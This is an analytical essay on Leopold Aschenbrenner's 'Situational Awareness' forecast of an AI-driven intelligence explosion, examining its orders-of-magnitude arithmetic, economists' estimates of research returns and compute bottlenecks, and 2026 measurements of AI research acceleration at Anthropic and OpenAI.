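# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and its forecast of a trend-following intelligence explosion

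## June 2024: From trend lines to superintelligence within a year

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) is a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about how quickly artificial intelligence will improve. It forecasts that by about 2027, AI systems will be able to do the whole job of a researcher or engineer at a leading AI lab, and that those systems will then take AI from roughly human level to far above it in perhaps a year. The second forecast draws on an idea from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at all intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines. He called the runaway process that would follow an "intelligence explosion". To put numbers on this idea, Aschenbrenner took public estimates of how fast the inputs to AI had been growing, extended them a few years, and tried to derive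 an intelligence explosion from them with as few extra assumptions as he could.

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University in 2021 as valedictorian at age nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In his short biography on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he lists research on economic growth, then work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems much smarter than people to reliably do what their makers intend. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company considered that a leak. He released the essay on 4 June, as Kannegieter (2024) notes in *AI Timelines and National Security*, and launched an investment firm alongside it, so he has had a financial stake in the forecast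 from the start. The firm lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026. In his letter to investors that November, he still expected full superintelligence in 2028, Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

### Counting the OOMs

"Situational Awareness" measures gains in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, five are a factor of 100,000, and half an OOM is about a factor of three. Gains from different sources multiply, so adding their OOMs gives the total.

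The first factor is bigger computers. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which the research group Epoch AI has estimated for OpenAI's language models: about 4 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 (2019), 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020), and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). That is growth of 2,000 to 10,000 times from GPT-2 to GPT-4. (Aschenbrenner writes 3,000 to 10,000, or roughly 3.5 to 4 OOMs.) For his projection, he relies on a longer record, in which the training computation of leading AI systems grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year over some fifteen years, mainly because companies kept spending more on it. He does not project forward the unusually fast growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which happened because OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to using an entire data centre.

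Better training methods add to the gains from hardware. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a lab gains as much as it would from ten times the hardware. Aschenbrenner therefore multiplies training computation by the gains from better algorithms and calls the product *effective compute*. The best data on those gains come from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or a hundredfold every four years. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The leading labs had by then stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so the data are thinnest for the most recent years, which matter most to the forecast.

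Here is the whole count, for the four years before GPT-4 and the four years after it:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4 (2023–2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The trend lines for hardware and algorithms each rise by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs over four years. The best guess in Aschenbrenner's table is 5 OOMs, so his headline hundred-thousandfold increase is about ten times what the trends alone would give. He takes 2 OOMs as his central figure for algorithms, so the other 3 must come from hardware, which would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called such a cluster "plausible" and considered one costing tens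 of billions, enough for 2 OOMs, very likely.

The bottom row, *unhobbling*, has no numbers. This is Aschenbrenner's word for removing limits on what a trained model can use of its abilities. After its main training run, a model only continues text. Developers can then train it further on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), let it write out its reasoning before it answers, connect it to a web browser, or wrap it in software that divides a job into planning, attempting and checking. These steps often cost a small fraction of the original training run and can greatly improve performance. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave a set of practical tasks to several versions of GPT-4 built on the same base model. The base model completed 5% of them, the version that OpenAI first released 20%, and a version with better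 tools and further training nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner guessed that gains of this kind were at least roughly as large as the gains from hardware, but admitted that they are hard to put on the same scale.

The unhobbling he most expected was more time to think. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. By that measure, GPT-4 could think for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human work, before its reasoning went wrong. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. A model that could work for that long, use a computer as an employee does and absorb a company's documents would be less like a chatbot and more like a remote colleague.

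### What five OOMs buy

To get from these inputs to an automated AI researcher, Aschenbrenner has to translate OOMs into ability, which he does by comparing models to students. He likens GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences and sometimes answer a simple question, to a preschooler; GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil; and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students on the exams people gave it, to a smart high-schooler. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly 5 OOMs of effective compute, plus unhobbling. He reasons that another 5 or so, plus more unhobbling, should produce a second jump of the same size, from a smart high-schooler to roughly the level of an expert with a doctorate.

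This is the least rigorous step in the essay. There is decent evidence that scores on many tests rise regularly with each OOM, given the right choice of axes, and people had a record of underestimating the rise. When researchers released MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. Professional forecasters expected modest gains, but the figure reached 50% a year later and was above 90% by 2024. The essay, however, converts OOMs into school ages, a scale on which nobody has defined equal steps, and uses a single past jump to estimate the size of the next one. The labels also reflect what impressed people at the time, which was mostly performance on short, self-contained questions, while a researcher's job consists largely of other work. GPT-4 was far better than a high-schooler at some things and worse at others. Aschenbrenner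 acknowledges in general terms that the comparison with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but his argument still depends on it.

He offers a partial defence in an addendum. He argues that one should be uncertain about how many OOMs a given ability requires, and then consider how quickly OOMs are being added. At about one a year, underestimating the requirement by 2 OOMs delays the result by only about two years. The defence holds only while that growth lasts, and he expects growth to slow sharply in the early 2030s, once spending approaches the limit of what large companies can afford. He therefore thinks the breakthrough will come this decade or possibly much later.

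A shortage of text could also have broken the trend earlier. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while a large public crawl of the web held about 30 trillion after the most obvious duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text in training helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to find a solution, such as having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, but he acknowledged "a very real chance things stall out".

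### A hundred million researchers

In the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner supposes that the first forecast has come true and asks what happens next. He argues that an intelligence explosion can start once AI can do AI research, even if it can't do every other job. This research consists of reading papers, having ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results, all of which can be done on a computer, without robots or wet laboratories. He adds that several of the field's big advances were, in hindsight, quite simple changes to a few lines of code.

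How many such researchers could a lab run? The answer is in a footnote, and it goes like this. By 2027 a leading company has tens of millions of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, counted in units of one older Nvidia chip, the A100. An hour on one of those costs about $1. OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 was about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar buys some 33,000 tokens. Then:

- 30 million GPUs × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour
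- one person thinking: 100 tokens a minute × 60 = 6,000 tokens an hour
- 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million people, which *Situational Awareness* rounds to 200 million
- half the GPUs set aside for experiments: about 100 million people

The least obvious assumption here is that a token from a much more capable model in 2027 will cost no more than a token from GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. Aschenbrenner argues that two effects roughly cancel. Under the usual rules for sizing a model, the cost of running it grows by half as many OOMs as the effective compute used to train it. Algorithmic gains supply about half of those OOMs of effective compute, and if they make models cheaper to run as well as to train, they offset the increase in running cost. He had one precedent, since GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

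The figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess, and the result depends directly on it. If a model needed 1,000 tokens to match a minute of a person's thinking, the 100 million would become 10 million. That is still tens of thousands of times the few hundred people who do this work at one lab, and Aschenbrenner says he intends the calculation only to show plausibility. The arithmetic counts thinking time. Converting that time into researchers requires the harder assumption that the model can do the whole job, which the first chapter was supposed to establish.

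A lab could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed, though this uses the chips less efficiently. Aschenbrenner uses a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, that a lab can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies. Starting from 100 million copies at five times human speed, Aschenbrenner gets about a million copies at about 100 times human speed.

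Aschenbrenner seems to have counted the speed twice there. The earlier calculation gave 100 million human-equivalents in total, which at five times human speed is only 20 million copies. The same trade then leaves about 200,000 very fast researchers instead of a million. This makes little difference to the argument, because each would still get through a year of thinking in under four days. He also expected the automated researchers to find large speedups early on, since a few hundred humans had recently achieved a roughly tenfold speedup in a year (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash against the original GPT-4). That is how he gets to his most extravagant figure, 100 million researchers who *each* work at 100 times human speed.

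### A decade of progress in a year

Algorithmic efficiency had been improving by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or 5 OOMs a decade. To fit a decade of progress into one year, the automated researchers have to improve algorithms ten times as fast as people did, with something like a million times the research effort. This is the essay's central inference, and its strength lies in the gap between those two numbers. If progress sped up in proportion to effort, the explosion would be over in minutes. Aschenbrenner's forecast needs only a tenfold speedup, which would happen even if the pace of progress grew as slowly as the sixth root of effort.

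So much of the extra research effort could be wasted without changing the conclusion. People who reject it have to show that something offsets nearly all of that effort. Aschenbrenner himself discusses the candidates, which are scarce computing power for experiments and ideas that get harder to find. The conclusion also requires that 5 more OOMs of efficiency remain to be discovered. He grants that there is a ceiling, since a gain of 25 OOMs would mean training a GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations. But he doubts that it is close, because the last decade yielded about 5 OOMs and people learn from far less data than models do.

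The forecast follows a trend because *Situational Awareness* has automated researchers making the same kind of progress as human researchers. They find better architectures and training methods, which add to effective compute, and ability rises with effective compute at the same rate as before. On a plot of ability against orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, the intelligence explosion continues the same curve by about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

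Plotted against calendar time, progress speeds up sharply. Before the explosion, effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year, half from hardware and half from algorithms. During it, algorithms contribute 5 OOMs a year and hardware still adds half an OOM, for a total of 5.5. An OOM that used to take a year takes nine or ten weeks. AI passes through every level on the way up but spends very little time at any of them. Progress in this forecast is therefore continuous but too fast to react to, although people sometimes assume that progress without a sudden jump would leave time to react.

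Only part of the forecast is an extrapolation. The 0.5 OOMs a year is a measured trend, but the tenfold acceleration is an inference about what a millionfold rise in research effort would do. No field has ever had such a rise, so there is no trend to extend. A reader can therefore accept every trend in the first chapter and still reject the second chapter's conclusion.

Aschenbrenner mentions one exception to this continuity in an aside, and calls it "kind of scary". Researchers can find improvements on small models week by week, but building them into a new frontier model takes a large training run that lasts months. In a year of explosive progress, a lab might do only one or two of these runs, so each would incorporate several OOMs of discoveries at once. With two runs, each new model would be about 2.5 OOMs ahead of the last, nearly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and nobody would have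 trained the full-sized models in between. The underlying knowledge would grow smoothly, but the systems people use and test would improve in steps. A lab could avoid some of this by giving up 1 of its 5 OOMs to make the runs ten times shorter, cutting three months to nine days, though a lab in a race might prefer to use that factor of ten for something else.

### The slower timetable

The simplest version of the forecast puts automated researchers in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. Aschenbrenner also gives a slower version, because he expects the last part of a researcher's job to be the hardest to automate. As long as people must do a tenth of the work, their speed limits how fast the rest can go. AI engineers with blind spots speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27. In 2027/28, systems that can do more than 90% of the job raise the pace to at least three times normal, which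 also helps fix their remaining shortcomings sooner. Full automation follows in 2028/29, with progress at ten times the normal pace or more, leading to superintelligence.

He has since stayed close to this second schedule. In the November 2026 letter, he estimated that AI was progressing at 1.5 to 2 times its earlier pace and expected about three years' worth of progress in 2027, according to the Tencent journalist 晓静 in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). He also projected that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He noted that the curve behind those dates was an assumption, not a fit to data, as 凤凰网 reported in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026).

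The slower schedule mostly lengthens the period in which AI is a very good but incomplete researcher. The step from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems stays short. The "mainline expectation" in *Situational Awareness* is that this step takes a year, though Aschenbrenner thought it might take only a few months, and at most a few years.

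## 2024 and 2025: Would scarce computing power or harder problems stop the acceleration?

Aschenbrenner's forecast requires algorithmic progress to go ten times faster once research effort has risen about a millionfold. Two months after he published it, Kannegieter objected that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Economists and forecasters have since studied two of these assumptions: that better algorithms won't get hard to find too quickly, and that huge numbers of researchers can make progress without much more computing power for their experiments. Other forecasts depend on them too, including *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues, which reaches superintelligence in 2027 by the same route.

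### Returns to research effort

In most fields the easy discoveries come first, so a steady rate of progress takes more and more researchers. Economists describe this with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to software, it is:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time, and is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, or r. In the long run, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

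Once AI systems do the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort E rises in proportion to efficiency A. Putting that into the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even without new chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth slows.

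*Situational Awareness* contains a quick estimate of r, although Aschenbrenner doesn't put it in those terms. On his trend line, efficiency grew a hundredfold in four years, while the number of people doing relevant work at a leading lab went from tens to hundreds. He called that perhaps a tenfold increase, and doubted it was even that much after adjusting for quality. A hundredfold gain from ten times the effort gives an r of about 2, well above the threshold.

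But this estimate attributes all of the progress to people, and the labs' computing power was growing too. Suppose the computing power for experiments followed Aschenbrenner's hardware trend and also grew a hundredfold. If labour and compute matter equally, the combined input grew by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32. Efficiency then doubled about 1.33 times for each doubling of both inputs. Automated researchers would double only the labour, which has half the weight, so r is half of 1.33, or about 0.67. On his numbers, r is below 1 if compute has more than a third of the weight.

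Dividing one growth rate by another also works only if both quantities are growing exponentially at a steady rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with an unusually detailed record. They converted its gains in playing strength into the equivalent savings in computation, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the formula to the whole record gives 0.83, about a third as much.

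For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people publishing on the subject:

| Software | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

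The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for logic solvers lies wholly above 1. The chess figure has the best data, but its measure of effort is computer tests, so it may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking. The vision and reinforcement-learning figures measure how efficiently a model can learn, but the feedback loop depends more directly on how efficiently a lab can run a model, since that determines how many automated researchers the lab gets.

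Aschenbrenner cited Epoch AI's work on returns to software R&D as support for explosive growth, but the group's own summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is more cautious. It considers accelerating growth likely if AI automates research and the stock of chips also keeps expanding, but finds no strong evidence that better software alone could produce it. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complicated ideas.

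Later estimates for AI research itself are similar. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report these values in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with 90% intervals, two of which extend well below 1. Using the average of the estimates, they calculate that under full automation each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

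If the same series continues, 5 OOMs take about a year and a half, and half of them come in the last two months. That's not far from Aschenbrenner's year, even without a sudden jump in the size of the workforce. The last part of the calculation deserves little trust, though, because a few days later the formula gives infinite efficiency, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is impossible. They also think that past growth in compute has pushed estimates of r upward. Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

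### If progress doesn't sustain itself

Aschenbrenner has a fallback argument in case r is below 1. He points out that raising a country's science spending from 1% to 20% of its income wouldn't raise its growth rate forever, but would speed up growth for decades. He expects automated researchers to provide a similar boost, large enough to improve algorithms by many OOMs before progress slows again.

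Jones's formula supports him here, perhaps more than one would expect. If effort jumps by a factor of M and then stays constant, progress returns to its old pace only after efficiency has grown by a factor of M^r. For a millionfold jump and the chess estimate of r, that growth is about 5 OOMs, which is the entire forecast gain. With the exponents from chess (λ of 0.39 and β of 0.48) and an old pace of half an OOM a year, about 4.4 of the 5 OOMs would come in the first year.

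A millionfold jump may be too generous. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's present chips could sustain the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands of people. A ten-thousandfold jump would still yield about 2.8 OOMs in the first year, more than five times the old pace. Nobody knows whether the chess exponents apply to AI research, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that an r somewhat below 1 doesn't by itself rule out a very fast year. However, the calculation treats all research effort as labour.

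### What researchers can do without more compute

Aschenbrenner considered compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. A million times as many researchers would share the same chips, and many of them might sit waiting for results. He credited the best version of this objection to his friend James Bradbury, who argued that academics contributed so little because they didn't have enough compute. Tens of thousands of people did machine-learning research at universities, but perhaps a thousand in the labs produced most of the progress at the frontier.

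Aschenbrenner replied that only thousands of those academics were of comparable quality, and that until recently most of them weren't working on language models. Those who were had no access to the labs' accumulated knowledge, and often compared their methods with badly tuned older ones. These explanations are reasonable, and they make academia a poor test because academics lacked several things at once.

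His other example is weaker. Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be progressing much faster. That is compatible with a compute bottleneck, because if research needs both people and compute, extra compute without extra people wouldn't help much.

How tight the limit is depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. A common formula, with labour L and compute C given equal weight, is:

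research input = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Set both inputs to 1 at the start, hold compute there and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the labour term shrinks to nothing, so research input can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, tabulates this ceiling for several values of ρ. The table below restates it in terms of σ, with the rows for 2 and 10 added from the same formula:

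| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that unlimited labour can add |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.77 | 10-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.87 | 102-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Small differences in σ therefore matter a great deal. Sceptics have taken values from studies of the wider economy, which give a low ceiling, and applied them to AI research. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, considers this the more precise form of the compute objection, and the more damaging one if the values apply to AI research. It is hard to see why they would apply with the accuracy needed to use the table.

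### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI labs directly. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably good substitutes.

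On that reading σ is 2.58, so compute would impose no ceiling. But frontier researchers may need experiments roughly as large as the latest model, and those were getting more expensive even as each unit of computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

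Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on the compute that labs used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it means that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed, so the data can't show how labs responded to such a change. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

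The first estimate also changes with the method. Calculating chip prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Still, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would allow a gain of around 300-fold. That is plenty for an initial tenfold speedup, but perhaps not enough to sustain it as ideas get harder to find. The important disagreement is about which kind of experiment matters.

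### How small can an experiment be?

Aschenbrenner thinks that automated researchers could use compute at least ten times as efficiently as people do. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. A model could also learn to predict results, as a senior researcher often can, by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. Much research already happens at small scale. The first version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight GPUs for a few days. He calculates that after five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a lab could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year.

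Whitfill and Wu's model includes this argument as a factor x, which multiplies the number of experiments and represents how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. The value of x doesn't affect their conclusions if it stays fixed, but automated researchers might raise it. If they could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many useful experiments, even if labour could not replace compute at all.

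A single tenfold improvement would still fall short of the forecast, because the two objections compound. If r is 2, Aschenbrenner's figure, and doubling effort doubles the pace, then further progress is about 300 times as hard after 5 OOMs of progress. To reach ten times its original pace at that point, a lab would need roughly 3,000 times its original research input, far more than it would gain by using the same compute ten times as well.

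Aschenbrenner argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so each OOM of training efficiency allows an OOM more experiments. This holds for experiments of a fixed size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, where the same advance also makes the frontier model larger in effective compute and the experiments have to grow with it. The number of experiments a lab can run then stays the same. I. J. Good's runaway process therefore depends on whether a result from a small model still holds for a big one.

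*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models, at different levels of performance. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a fairly modest level and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The choice between two common optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) seemed to matter equally at every scale, as did the changes between an early transformer and a modern one.

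This weakens the trend that Aschenbrenner extrapolates. Some apparent algorithmic progress came from using the same invention on bigger computers, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part again. This is also a reason to suspect that r is lower than the historical record suggests. The result is less discouraging for small experiments. A small test would have badly understated the transformer's advantage but still shown that it was the better design. Ideas that look useless at small scale and work only at large scale are more worrying, and comparing two known designs can't show how common they are.

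In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish between compute for experiments, for running automated researchers and for training their successors. A shortage of any of these can weaken the feedback loop. A shortage of people can also weaken it if AI can do only some parts of the research. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which an explosion can still happen despite such gaps in automation, if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. They know of no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

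Chan and colleagues call the evidence on experiments mixed. Based on the limited data available, they think an explosion through software alone is not possible if the compute researchers need grows in proportion to the largest training runs. It may be possible if researchers can keep extrapolating from small runs. To estimate the returns properly, they would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and most of that information is held inside the companies.

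## 2026: The first measurements of faster AI research

By late 2026, most of the four years covered by Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude (OOMs) had passed, and many of his forecasts had come true. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, who lists several: spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for software firms, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Witt's list doesn't include the forecast that the intelligence explosion depends on, which is that an AI system will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027.

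### The forecasts so far

Computing power has grown roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted that the largest training cluster of 2026 would need about one gigawatt, and in September Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. The world's supply of chips is growing a little more slowly than his trend line. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 OOMs) since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing power used for a single training run can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it, but only temporarily.

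According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner estimated in his November letter to investors that effective compute had grown about tenfold a year in recent years, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three. This is the trend he extrapolated in 2024, but outsiders still can't verify the contribution from algorithms.

The public evidence on what models can do is better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of ability began rising faster in 2024, around the release of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Aschenbrenner had expected this unhobbling more than any other. METR measures progress by how long a person would need to do the programming tasks that models can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude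 Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most of these measures cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up equally on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Models easily met Aschenbrenner's forecast for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best model in 2024 answered about 60% correctly, compared with about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant subject, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on the subset of questions that labs usually use.

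Aschenbrenner's date for an automated researcher is still a year away. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, a few months after Aschenbrenner's date. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

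OpenAI's figures from November show how uneven these systems are. Its agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data from OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks would predict. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best model of September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's is about 9 minutes.

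Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the benchmark figure was still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. He also had to answer critics who suspected that Anthropic was far ahead, or that some of the tasks were impossible, which would make an 80% success rate very hard to reach. Still, an agent that completes nearly half of the long tasks can fail often on short ones, and a lab can't hand over a researcher's whole job to it.

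### METR's look inside Anthropic

None of this measures whether AI is speeding up AI research. That requires data that companies keep private, and in August 2026 Anthropic let METR see a good deal of it. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

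The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

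The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that one could argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He says the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other companies. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

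METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would put Anthropic at about 1.7 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague review that person's work. These precautions are sensible, but readers still have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration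 comes from AI, which is the most important question.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Growth in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount a year later. If Anthropic was late to train reasoning models at large scale, the same one-time improvement would explain both changes.

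This is a serious objection. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the new rate after 2024, so a year of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR may well have evidence that settles the question, but it's in the part that Anthropic removed.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speedup in the research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. She is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment. With Aschenbrenner's trend lines, the calculation goes like this:

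- On the old trend, hardware and algorithms each add about half an OOM a year, for a total of 1.
- If the total doubles and hardware doesn't speed up, algorithms must add 1.5 OOMs, three times their old pace. (Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.)
- If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the labour speedup needed today at perhaps tenfold.

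Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, which she considers a surprisingly good match. Such reports deserve some suspicion, because in a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Newer models do seem to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

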